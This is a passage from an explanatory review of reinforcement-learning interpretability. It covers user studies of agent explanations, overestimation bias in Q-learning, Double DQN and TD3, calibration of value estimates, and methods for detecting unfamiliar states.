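Both networks are also unusually convenient to study because their activations line up with the squares of a board, so researchers know where to look for information about a given square. A robot's network may not have such a layout. Even for Sokoban, researchers had to guess which concepts to probe for, and later had to label 96 channels by hand. An automatic method can save some of this labour; it recovered the box and agent channels with an F1 of 0.74.

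Twenty-one of the 96 channels still have no label. Taufeeque and colleagues also cannot explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle sometimes changes the plan for no good reason. These unexplained plan changes matter most for robustness.

The findings have mostly explained failures after the fact. A stress test revealed the problem with large boards before anyone knew about fading routes. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved, so they could not have found the overridden solutions.

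A small Sokoban experiment comes closest to a forecast. Taufeeque and colleagues reasoned from the way routes grow that the network favours whichever route connects first, even if it is longer. They gave it two partly drawn routes, of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares from completion, and it chose the longer one. They had correctly predicted this poor choice, but they had to write the half-finished routes into the network's memory themselves. In ordinary play, the shorter route usually connects first.

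## Do explanations help people understand an agent?

Taufeeque and colleagues could predict a poor choice by their Sokoban agent because they had studied its network channel by channel. An operator is more likely to get a highlighted picture, a short video or a few sentences. To find out whether these help, researchers can ask people what they think of an explanation or set them a task that requires understanding the agent, and the results of the two methods often differ.

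### Opinions and performance

Questionnaires ask people to rate, usually from 1 to 5, how satisfying an explanation is, how well they understood it and how far they trust the agent. Researchers often take the questions from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), which also warns that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems. Recent work still uses opinions as evidence. For example, *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) reports that experts found its graphs of cause and effect useful for inspecting an agent's strategy in a war game. This suggests that people would be willing to use the graphs, but not that the experts understood the strategy correctly.

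*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) calls for tests of what people can do with an explanation. Each measure it describes has a weakness.

| What researchers measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicting the agent's next action | May be easy to guess, and reveals little about a plan of hundreds of moves |
| Naming the agent's overall goal | Requires a separately trained agent for each possible goal |
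| Naming its next sub-goal | Nobody has an agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Saying what change would alter its action | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |
| Completing a task with the agent | A team can succeed without any explanation |
| Staying out of the agent's way | Hard to measure |
| Time taken to answer | Very noisy |

An explanation can also contain the answer to a question meant to test understanding. A counterfactual picture shows a change that would alter the agent's action, so there is little point in asking people who have seen the picture to name such a change. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that gets no explanation, since people may do well without one.

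*Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic, 2024) tested "even if" explanations, which describe a different situation in which the agent would still have made the same choice. The 90 participants saw nine examples, then predicted the moves of an agent that hunts a dragon on a small grid. They were right 69%, 75% or 78% of the time, depending on which of three algorithms had produced the explanations, a difference small enough to be chance. All three kinds may have helped, but the study had no comparison group that saw no explanations, and people who know that the agent is after the dragon might guess most of its moves anyway.

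### Naming a Ms. Pac-Man agent's goal

Predicting one move does not require knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, therefore trained four DQN agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

- Eat dots: +1 for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: +1 for each pill and for each ghost eaten.
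- Survive: +0.5 for every time step alive.
- Lose a life: −0.5 for every time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

The researchers included the last goal to see whether people could recognise behaviour that makes no sense for a human player. They recruited 100 people online. Each question showed a game situation with an explanation of one agent's decision, and participants chose one of the four goals and said how confident they were. Everyone answered four questions for each of four explanation methods, which gave 400 answers per method.

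| Method | What people saw | Correct | Rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar situation | A video of what the agent did from a similar point in its training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | A picture marking what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

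Guessing would be right 25% of the time. A group of guessers giving 400 answers would usually score between about 21% and 29%, so the scores with the saliency map and with the next-action sentence were not clearly better or worse than guessing.

The two more successful methods deal with the agent's future, while the other two deal only with its next action, which is weak evidence about a goal. Suppose the dot-eating agent heads for the nearest dot at 60% of junctions and the surviving agent does so at 40%. Someone who thinks the two goals equally likely and sees one move towards a dot should put the probability of "eat dots" at 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 60%. If the agent heads for the dot at eight junctions out of ten, and each choice is independent, the odds become

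(0.6/0.4)⁸ × (0.4/0.6)² = 1.5⁶ ≈ 11 to 1,

or about 92%. A video lets people gather this kind of evidence.

The expected-rewards method helped mainly with one goal. People recognised the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only one with negative expected rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to guessing. The video was the only method with accuracy clearly above guessing for every goal, ranging from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for pills and ghosts.

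With the next-action sentence, people identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time, partly because they tended to answer "survive". They gave that answer to 36% of all the next-action questions, so they would have got about 36% of the survival questions right even if they had learned nothing from the sentence. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to stay alive.

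The saliency map misled people more consistently. For all four goals, the most popular answer was wrong. For example, the most common answer for the dot-eater was "eat energy pills and ghosts", and for the agent that was trying to die it was "eat dots", with 37 of 100 answers. Towers and colleagues point out that a map can reveal a goal only if people and the network treat the same features as important for that goal. A bright ghost could mean that the agent is hunting it, fleeing from it or trying to run into it.

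The study had no group without an explanation, but Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a plain description of the next action can serve as a baseline. Against that baseline, the saliency map added nothing. The study also had no group that watched ordinary footage of the agents. The video may have worked only because it showed more of the agent's behaviour, and any other clip might have worked just as well.

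Better instructions and better agents might have raised the scores. Several participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and the agents, trained for only 10 million steps, sometimes made moves that did not suit their goals.

### Confidence and ratings

Participants were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers. Of those answers, 38% were correct, compared with 31% of the rest. Confidence was somewhat more informative with the video, where 57% of the confident answers were correct, but with the saliency map only 24% were. Participants were very confident in 48 of their answers about the next-action sentence and got 10 of them right.

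People's ratings were also a poor guide to their accuracy. They rated their understanding of the next-action sentence almost as highly as their understanding of the video, but were 24 percentage points less accurate with it. They were second most accurate with the expected-rewards chart but gave it the lowest ratings for confidence, ease and understanding, so a developer who relied on the ratings would have discarded it before the saliency map.

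### Where explanations helped

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) asked 70 people to work out why an agent had failed to make coffee. The recipes were fictional, with ingredients such as lava, so that participants could not rely on common sense. In training, the agents had always found every object in its usual place. The researchers then removed, moved or blocked one object and recorded what went wrong.

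All participants watched a video of the failure and saw four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of what the world should have looked like for the agent to take the right action. Participants then chose one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

People with the extra pictures found the cause 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for people without them. The improvement was largest when an essential object had moved (from 33% to 86%). When a non-essential object was missing, accuracy rose from 3% to 27%, so most people still failed even with the pictures. People with the pictures also reported less mental effort and took no longer. They reported more satisfaction and trust too, although both groups had watched the same agents fail in the same ways.

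This is good evidence that an explanation can help people find a fault, but this type of explanation was well suited to revealing this particular fault. Singh and colleagues had deliberately overfitted the agents to unchanging surroundings, so a picture of the world an agent expected closely resembled the world before anyone tampered with it. Participants could therefore find the fault by comparing two images, without working out the agent's goal or how it weighed one thing against another.

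*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that fits a decision tree to an agent's behaviour, finds the tests in the tree that lead to the agent's current action, and uses a language model to put them into ordinary prose. In a simulated search-and-rescue mission, 29 participants watched an agent, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again.

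Their predictions were significantly better with these explanations than with none. The size of the benefit is unclear, because the main text and the appendix give the same figures for different comparisons. The odds of a correct prediction were either 4 or 14 times as high. If people had been right half the time without an explanation, this would mean 80% or 93% with one. A second try at the same question may help, but it can't explain the whole result, because people did significantly worse when the model wrote the explanation from examples of the agent's behaviour, and also when they saw only the list of tests.

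Accuracy did not differ significantly when a human expert wrote the explanations, though a study this small could easily miss a real difference. Participants still preferred the expert's explanations. They showed no clear preference between the language model's more useful explanations and those based on examples. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but said they liked it anyway because it could have been true of another agent. Participants also could not reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts.

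The agents in this experiment seem to have followed hand-written strategies, such as exploring every room before clearing any rubble. A person who is told such a strategy can often predict the agent's next move. An agent that learned its policy by trial and error may not follow a strategy that is so easy to state.

Studies that compare one kind of explanation with another report smaller improvements. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) reports that people predicted an agent's actions in the strategy game StarCraft II better with causal explanations than with two alternatives. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) tested summaries of how a team of agents divides up and orders its tasks. Twenty participants correctly answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions with the new summaries and 3.1 with an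 older kind. They rated the two about equally on six of seven qualities, even though they already knew their scores. In a second study, with 21 people, explanations that answered specific questions about the team improved both accuracy and ratings.

In the successful cases, the explanation contained most of the information the task required. The coffee pictures showed what had changed, and the search-and-rescue explanations described the strategy behind the next move. In Ms. Pac-Man, people had to infer a long-term goal, but two of the four methods gave them information about only one decision. A saliency map that doesn't help people infer a long-term goal might still help an engineer notice that an agent relies on hint pixels at the top of the screen.

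### False pictures of an agent

People form their own theories about an agent, and an explanation has to compete with these. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) describe what they learned from an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, a US defence research agency. Their participants, who had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft II, defended a base with two groups of marines and could hand one group to an agent. The researchers had built the agent to fail in about a third of the attack waves. One of its faults appeared only when an enemy was in the bottom-left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

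Many participants explained the agent's behaviour as if it were a person. One said, "It is scared of the big enemies." Others attributed goals and tactics to behaviour as simple as attacking the nearest enemy. Some dismissed the agent after a few failures, perhaps because computer players in commercial games rarely fail so badly. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because a human would never fail in that way.

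Changing these beliefs took instruction as well as explanations. An experimenter taught participants to use the interface, had them read explanations aloud and reflect on them, and showed them contrasting examples of good and bad play. Participants then became better at judging when to use the agent, and their scores rose. Some lured enemies out of the bottom-left quarter to keep the fault from appearing. Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement without explanations. As in the coffee study, however, the researchers had planted the faults, and a single sentence could describe each one.

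People also misjudge agents that are still learning. In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) analysed 816 statements by people describing how agents learn. Observers often mistook exploration for aimlessness, overlooked gradual progress and took visible success as the only sign of learning. One wrote, "The robot is not learning here at all." In Q-learning, an agent may correct its value estimates for a long time before its behaviour changes, so a person teaching a robot might interrupt it when it is learning most.

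Hilpert and colleagues propose showing people the average size of the agent's recent corrections:

Insightₜ = (|δₜ₋₁| + |δₜ₋₂| + … + |δₜ₋ₙ|) / N

where δ is the gap between the old value estimate and the one formed a step later, and N is the number of recent steps. They have tested this signal in simulation, but not yet on people. If rewards depend on chance, the gaps never disappear, so the signal could stay high after the agent has learned all it can.

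*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) warns that people tend to assume an updated agent is better than the previous version.

A language model that writes explanations can make similar errors. Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 20 situations in which the agents were exploring but their next move was also consistent with a rescue. When GPT-4 was given only examples of the agents' behaviour, it identified the strategy in none of them, because it tended to describe the agents as trying to rescue victims. When it was given the tests from the decision tree instead, it identified the strategy in 18.

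### Agents without a general rule

Sometimes the problem is in the agent rather than the explanation. Before their StarCraft II study, Druce and colleagues trained a DQN to play Amidar, a maze game that earlier researchers had used to test saliency maps. The agent played about as well as a person and sometimes turned onto a side path just before an enemy reached it. Druce and colleagues wanted to explain such moves with statements like "it turned west to avoid the enemy, and would have gone straight on if the enemy had not been there".

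Their program could not produce sensible explanations because the agent reacted inconsistently when they varied the situation. They first suspected the program, but then they removed enemies, marked parts of the maze as already visited and moved the player elsewhere, and the agent's score collapsed each time. They concluded that the agent had memorised good actions for familiar situations without learning a general rule. They compared it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so and has no idea what to do in a scene the script does not cover.

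Like the Amidar agent, Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle are brittle, but one sentence describes their shortcut. Druce and colleagues found no short account of the Amidar agent's actions, in terms of enemies and unvisited paths, that held from one situation to the next. They called such actions "fundamentally unexplainable", which goes too far, because the actions did have causes. An accurate explanation for the agent's user might be that it plays well only in situations very close to those it has practised. For teamwork, Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler and more consistent agent may be a better partner than a more capable one that people cannot predict.

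## Do an agent's own numbers say how likely it is to succeed?

A person who cannot get a readable account of an agent's strategy may still want to know when to rely on the agent. The network already outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the return, but neither is the agent's chance of success, even though both look like measures of confidence.

### Action probabilities

Take an agent with two actions that pay 0.51 and 0.49 on average. If it picks the first with probability p, its average reward is

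0.51p + 0.49(1 − p) = 0.49 + 0.02p

This keeps rising until p = 1, so the best policy always picks the first action. A fully trained agent would therefore assign a probability of 100% to an action barely better than the alternative. If the rewards are 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, it would still lose 49% of the time.

The evidence for the advantage can also be weak. An experimenter would have to try each action about 5,000 times before a difference of 0.02 amounted to two standard errors. Policy-gradient training changes the action probabilities before there is that much evidence, so early luck can push the probability of either action towards 1.

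The bonus that keeps an agent exploring also changes the probabilities. If the designer adds β times the entropy of the policy (a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices) to the reward, the best value of p becomes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.02/β))

The same two actions then get 55% and 45% with β = 0.1, 88% and 12% with β = 0.01, and practically 100% and 0% with β = 0.001. An even split is not in itself evidence that the agent is likely to fail, because a policy that chooses at random between two moves that are both certain to win never loses.

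### Why value estimates come out too high

V and Q do at least predict the return. If only the next point in Pong counted and there were no discounting, a V of 0.7 would mean an 85% chance of winning that point, because 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. In the real game, V combines several future points and discounts each by its delay, so it can't be converted so simply into a chance of winning. V is also likely to be too high.

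Suppose four actions each have a true value of 0, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the Q-learning update uses the largest of the four. At least one error is positive in 15 cases out of 16, and the largest estimate averages 1.03.

The bias usually grows with the number of actions. In van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, the authors work out a case with independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. The largest of m such errors averages

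(m − 1) / (m + 1)

which is 0.33 for two actions, 0.60 for four and 0.89 for the 18 actions of a full Atari controller. They also prove that the errors need not be random or independent. If the actions are equally good and the errors cancel out across them without all being 0, the largest estimate must be too high.

Each update then passes the bias to the state before. Imagine that every state has four worthless actions, that each update replaces the old estimates completely, and that fresh errors appear every time. With a discount factor of 0.99, an average bias of b becomes

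0.99 × (b + 1.03)

Starting from 0, the bias is 1.02 after one update, about 10 after ten and about 65 after a hundred. It approaches 0.99 × 1.03 / 0.01 ≈ 102, even though the true value of every action is 0. The bias is smaller in real games because episodes end, which stops it from building up indefinitely, and because one action is often clearly better than the rest.

*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) describes an experiment that added zero-mean noise to the estimates used in updates. The noise raised the usual Q-learning targets, which use the maximum estimate across actions, but hardly affected an update that averages over the actions the policy would take. Designers still use the maximum because it can speed up learning.

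Inflated estimates do not always harm play, because if every Q value is too high by the same amount, the best action stays the same. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's predictions with the discounted rewards it then collected, and found overestimation in all 49 Atari games they tested. In Pong, the overestimation was slight and the agent still played optimally. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates rose sharply during training.

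### Two estimates instead of one

Double Q-learning trains two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂. When it updates Q₁, it lets Q₁ pick the next action but takes that action's value from Q₂:

r + γ Q₂(s′, the action with the highest Q₁(s′, a′))

In the example with four worthless actions, the action chosen using Q₁ is still one whose value Q₁ overestimates. But Q₂'s errors are independent of Q₁'s, so its estimate for that action averages 0, which is correct.

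The method can underestimate the correct value when the actions differ in value. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, with the same kind of errors as before. The correct value is 1, and the ordinary maximum averages 1.20. Q₁ picks the better action only 76% of the time, so the double estimate averages 0.76.

Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted the idea to deep networks as Double DQN. DQN already keeps a delayed copy of its network to stabilize training, and they used this copy as Q₂. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score, the median score over 49 games rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN. When play began from positions reached by a human expert, the median rose from 47.5% to 88.4%, so the change also made agents more robust to unfamiliar starts.

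A delayed copy shares most of the original's errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) measured the remaining bias. They let each trained agent play, averaged its Q values over every move it made, and subtracted the average discounted return that followed. Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, in which their agents earned no reward.

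They then trained two Q functions properly, with different amounts of sharing between them.

| What the two Q functions share | Bias | Score compared with Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| All but the output layer | Smaller than Double DQN's in 42 of 57 games | +31% |
| The early, picture-processing layers | Lower again, often an underestimate | +32% |
| Nothing | Lowest, often an underestimate | +23% |

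Overestimation fell as the networks shared less, but completely separate networks improved the score least. When Nagarajan and colleagues also gave those networks separate training data, the estimates fell further and the agents played poorly. Two networks that share nothing have less to learn from, which can hurt performance more than the overestimation did.

### The minimum of two critics

Robot actions such as applying torque can take any value in a range, so a program cannot list them all and compare them one by one. Actor-critic methods therefore train one network, the actor, to choose actions that a second network, the critic, rates highly. This training does not compute an explicit maximum over actions, but it still pushes the actor toward actions whose value the critic overestimates.

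Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, tested this on two simulated walking robots. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return from 1,000 episodes, and found a very clear overestimate. A delayed copy hardly helped, because the actor changes so slowly that the copy and the original are nearly the same. Their method, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate:

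r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

They accepted that this could produce underestimates. Those errors tend not to spread because an actor avoids actions with low estimates, but it keeps returning to actions with inflated estimates.

They also showed that small errors can add up even when no maximum is taken. If each estimate is 0.01 higher than the reward plus the discounted next estimate, and γ is 0.99, the total error can reach 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1, which is a whole point in Pong.

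Taking the minimum can overcorrect and make value estimates too low. For an action worth 0, the lower of two independent estimates with the errors used above averages −0.56. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) lists several later algorithms designed to counter TD3's underestimation. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) replaces the minimum with the average or the maximum of the two critics' estimates. This raised the value estimates and often improved the performance of agents with small actor networks. In some tasks, these agents outperformed a full-sized actor trained with the minimum.

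So the right amount of pessimism depends on the task and the network. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) scales it with the estimated variance of the update targets, which lowers the estimate most where the targets are least certain. An operator cannot use any of these methods to determine how far a particular estimate is off.

### Learning from a fixed set of records

An agent that can act in its environment can correct its overestimates. If it overestimates the return from an untried action, it will try the action, receive less than it expected and lower the estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from records, such as logs of past medical treatments, so it cannot test its estimates this way.

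An agent that learns only from recorded data may have no example of some action in a given state. Its network still estimates a value for that action by extrapolating from other cases. If that estimate happens to be the highest for the state, the training update uses it and passes any error back to the values of earlier states. The agent gathers no new experience that could correct the error.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, demonstrated the problem with a simulated one-legged robot. They trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same data, but only one of them had chosen the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. An agent trained on records from a trained expert also failed to learn the task. It soon came to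 prefer actions the expert had never taken, and its estimates grew without limit.

To fix this, they restricted the agent to actions similar to those in the records. A year later, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reported the same weakness on Atari games, where existing methods did worse than the policy that had collected the data. The methods that played best also had stable value estimates.

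### What calibration measures

Nagarajan and colleagues measured the gap as an average over all moves, so estimates that are too high in some positions can cancel others that are too low. Calibration is a stricter test because it compares forecasts with results separately at each level of confidence.

Here is an invented example with 100 rallies of Pong, for an agent that forecasts its chance of winning each one.

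| Forecast | Rallies | Won | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 10 points |
| 60% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 0 points |
| 20% | 20 | 8 (40%) | 20 points |

The average forecast is 67% and the agent wins 66% of the rallies, which looks excellent. The expected calibration error weights each gap by its share of the rallies:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |f_b − c_b|

where n_b is the number of rallies in group b, N is the total, f_b is the share won and c_b is the average forecast. Here it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points. The agent is overconfident when it expects to win and too pessimistic when it expects to lose.

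A low calibration error does not make a forecast useful. An agent that succeeds in 66% of rallies could forecast 66% for every rally and have an error of 0, but an operator could not use those forecasts to identify the rallies in danger. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) explains that a good forecast must also be sharp, with probabilities as close to 0 or 1 as the evidence allows.

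The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), so lower is better. The constant forecast scores 0.224 and the agent's original forecasts score 0.213, so the miscalibrated agent is more informative. Changing its 90% to 80% and its 20% to 40% lowers the score to 0.200. This kind of correction after training is called recalibration, and engineers should check it on rallies they did not use to fit it.

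### Bellman calibration

Testing a value estimate this way requires the full return that followed each state, and those returns may not exist. For example, a hospital that wants to predict the results of a new treatment rule has records only of what its doctors did under the old one.

van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a test that needs only single steps. A value estimate v is Bellman calibrated if

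v(S) = E[R + γ v(S′) | v(S)]

where S is a state, R the reward that follows, S′ the next state, and E the average when the policy under study chooses the actions. In words, among all states that receive the same value, the average reward plus the discounted value of the next state should equal that value. Suppose the states valued at 10 bring an average reward of 1 and lead to states valued at 8 on average. With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.99 × 8 = 8.92, so by this test the estimate of 10 is 1.08 too high.

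The true value function always passes this test. If an estimate passes, then at every level of predicted value it matches, on average, the reward from the next step plus the discounted estimate made after it. Errors for individual states can still cancel out among states with the same predicted value. For example, if the average reward is 0.02 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, an estimate of 2 for every state passes, since 0.02 + 0.99 × 2 = 2, even though it is the same for good and hopeless positions. The later estimate may also be wrong, so passing does not prove that the predictions will match the full returns.

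Van der Laan and Kallus prove a limit on the damage:

error in v ≤ [√C / (1 − γ)] × (calibration error + refinement error)

C is 1 if the policy keeps visiting the same mix of states as in the records, and larger if the mix changes. The refinement error is the error that remains after the best possible relabelling of the old estimates. If a safe state and a dangerous one both have an estimated value of 5, no relabelling can separate them. The limit is also loose. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front is at least 100, so a calibration error of 0.01 allows an error of 1 in the value.

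The correction does not change the trained network. A program sorts recorded states into bins by their original value, then replaces each bin's value with the average of the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It repeats this with the corrected values until they settle. If the records come from a different policy, the program must also adjust for how often each policy takes each action.

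In simulations where training had stopped too early, this kind of correction cut the squared error of the value estimates by about 20%. In another simulation, where the rewards had changed since training, a correction fitted to only 100 recent steps cut it by about 37%. These were favourable cases, because the estimates still ranked states usefully and mainly had the wrong scale.

The researchers also tested a more realistic case in which a network estimated Q from records of a simulated hopping robot. Their recommended correction reduced the Bellman calibration error by 21% or 23%, depending on how they measured it. The squared gap between each estimate and its one-step target did not improve, and the error in predicting a policy's overall return fell by only about 2%. Simpler corrections could make calibration worse. The method becomes unreliable when the records contain few of the actions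 the new policy would choose.

Such a correction may not change what the agent does. If it keeps the Q-values in the same order, the action with the highest value stays the same. The correction helps whoever uses the corrected values, for instance to decide when a person should take over.

### Does calibration improve decisions?

Calibration can change an agent's choices when the agent plans with its forecasts. Malik and colleagues studied agents that learn to predict what will happen next and choose actions by comparing predicted outcomes. They used held-out data to fit a correction to the predicted probabilities, then let the agents plan with the corrected probabilities.

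One task was to order perishable goods, using sales records from a supermarket chain in Ecuador. The agent lost a point for each unit that spoiled and for each unit that customers wanted but could not buy. The table gives the results for 100 products over three months. The simple rule kept stock at 1.5 times the expected demand.

| | Calibrated | Uncalibrated | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units wasted | 7,466 | 3,148 | 13,699 |
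| Units short | 9,327 | 17,358 | 11,817 |
| Total loss | 16,793 | 20,506 | 25,516 |

The uncalibrated agent wasted less but ran out far more often. Calibration reduced the total loss by 18% according to these figures, though the paper's text gives 14%.

Calibration also helped an agent that learns by trying options whose reward might plausibly be high. On a task built from census data, its total reward rose from 208 to 604, out of a possible 1,200. Calibration made little difference on artificial data that fitted the agent's assumptions, where the forecasts should have been well calibrated already. With a simulated running robot, the calibrated agent came close to the best known performance using half the experience that the previous leading method needed. But Malik and colleagues acknowledge that badly calibrated forecasts can work well if they rank the actions correctly.

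### Conformal calibration

Conformal methods leave an estimate unchanged and put a margin around it. An engineer sets aside some data, records how far off each prediction on it was, and sorts the errors by size. With 99 errors and a target of 90%, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If new cases come from the same source as the set-aside data, at least 90% of new errors will fall within that margin on average, whatever the error distribution.

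In *Echoes of Socratic Doubt*, Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to a deep Q-network that predicts a range of possible returns. They adjusted the range to contain 90% of the update targets and used the resulting uncertainty to guide exploration. On miniature Atari games, their agent matched or beat similar methods and learned faster. However, the targets are partly the network's own estimates, so the range may not contain 90% of actual returns.

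In offline learning, conformal calibration can help decide how cautious an agent should be. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) trains several value networks and measures how much they disagree about each state. It divides this disagreement by a conformal margin, calculated from the gaps between successive value estimates on held-out data, and lowers its value estimates more where the result is high. Across nine simulated robot tasks, it scored 85.2 on average, compared with 81.6 for IQL, the method it builds on, which is equally cautious in every state.

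On one task, with records from a hopping robot that was still learning, removing the calibration step reduced the score from 59.3 to 16.1. Each figure comes from a single run. In the main results, the full method averaged 101.6 over three runs on the same task. If the run that scored 59.3 was one of them, the other two must have averaged about 123, so it is hard to know how much to trust the comparison.

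Upadhyay also chose the strength of the pessimism separately for each task. Two methods that use more computation and no conformal step averaged 89.7 and 92.9. The margin is a single number for the whole task. It puts the networks' disagreement on a common scale but does not guarantee that the estimate for any particular state is within a stated distance of the true value.

The 90% guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the held-out ones, so a margin fitted to ordinary Pong would carry no guarantee against a lazy opponent.

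## Can an agent tell when a situation is new to it?

An agent facing a lazy opponent for the first time should distrust its usual play and ask for help. To do so, it must estimate its epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from lack of experience. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) shows that whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric (due to chance) depends on the data. Its example is a program that predicts how far cars travel on a motorway in a given time. If nobody records the cars' speeds, the unexplained differences in distance are aleatoric. If the records include speed but every car so far has driven at the same speed, the program's uncertainty about a faster car is epistemic. Asking for help makes sense mainly when the uncertainty is epistemic, because a person faces the same chance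 events as the agent.

### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Training pushes their value estimates together on familiar states, but nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, have each of K networks predict an average return μₖ and a spread σₖ, and then calculate

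epistemic uncertainty = (1/K) Σ (μₖ − μ̄)²

aleatoric uncertainty = (1/K) Σ σₖ

where μ̄ is the average of the K predictions. Suppose four networks evaluate two Pong positions. In the first, a familiar toss-up, they all predict a return of 0 with a spread of 1. In the second, they predict 0.9, −0.8, 0.5 and −0.6, each with a spread of 0.1. The average prediction is 0 both times, but the epistemic score is 0 in the first position and 0.52 in the second, where the agent should ask for help.

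Training and running K separate networks takes about K times as much computation as one. Sedlmeier and colleagues reduced this by giving one network ten output layers that share the earlier layers. In some versions, they trained each output layer on only a random part of the data, so that the output layers would not all learn the same thing.

The worst failure occurs when the members agree on a wrong value. They learn from the same game by the same method, so they can all learn the same shortcut. If every member judges a position by the opponent's paddle, they may all give the same wrong value when the paddle stops following the ball. Any overestimation they share also cancels out of the score.

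Dropout needs only one network. The program switches off a random selection of the network's units, records the prediction, repeats this many times and uses the variance of the predictions as its estimate of uncertainty. Training takes little compute, but Sedlmeier and colleagues ran the network 40 or 80 times for each estimate. The method can fail because the variance comes from the random switching and need not reflect how much data the network has seen. Charpentier and colleagues point to a proof that dropout's uncertainty need not shrink as data accumulate.

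### Distance from familiar states

Another approach ignores the agent's predictions and measures how far a state lies from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance D is given by

D² = (s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m)

where m is the average training state and Σ records how much each quantity varies and how the quantities vary together. In ordinary Pong, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 0.996. If both are one standard deviation above average, D is about 1. If only the paddle is, D is about 11, so a detector given these two heights would flag many of the lazy opponent's positions immediately.

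This distance takes almost no computation, but it measures each state separately. If a sensor reports everything a few steps late, each state still looks ordinary, so the detector does not flag the delay.

Some networks measure familiarity in their own internal representation of the state. Deep kernel learning, for example, makes a prediction less certain the further the state lies from stored reference points. An evidential network estimates how densely the training data cover the area around a state, n, and mixes its prediction with a deliberately vague default:

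(n₀ × default + n × prediction) / (n₀ + n)

With n₀ = 1, the prediction gets 99% of the weight when n is 99, but only 9% when n is 0.1. Both methods need only one run of the network, but they can miss changes in anything the internal representation leaves out. For example, if an agent follows only the paddle, they can miss a change to the ball.

### Errors in predicting the next state

A learned model of the environment predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the size of its error, ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖, is the novelty score. If the agent sends a command to move a robot's leg and the leg stays still because the motor has jammed, the error is large even though the robot's position is familiar. A model trained on normal Pong should also make large errors when the opponent's paddle stops following the ball.

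This score can be high because the next state depends on chance. It can also be low in a place the agent has never visited, if things there move in the usual way. A more elaborate version, PEDM, draws several possible next states from an ensemble of models and keeps the smallest error, so a chance outcome counts as familiar if any draw comes close to it.

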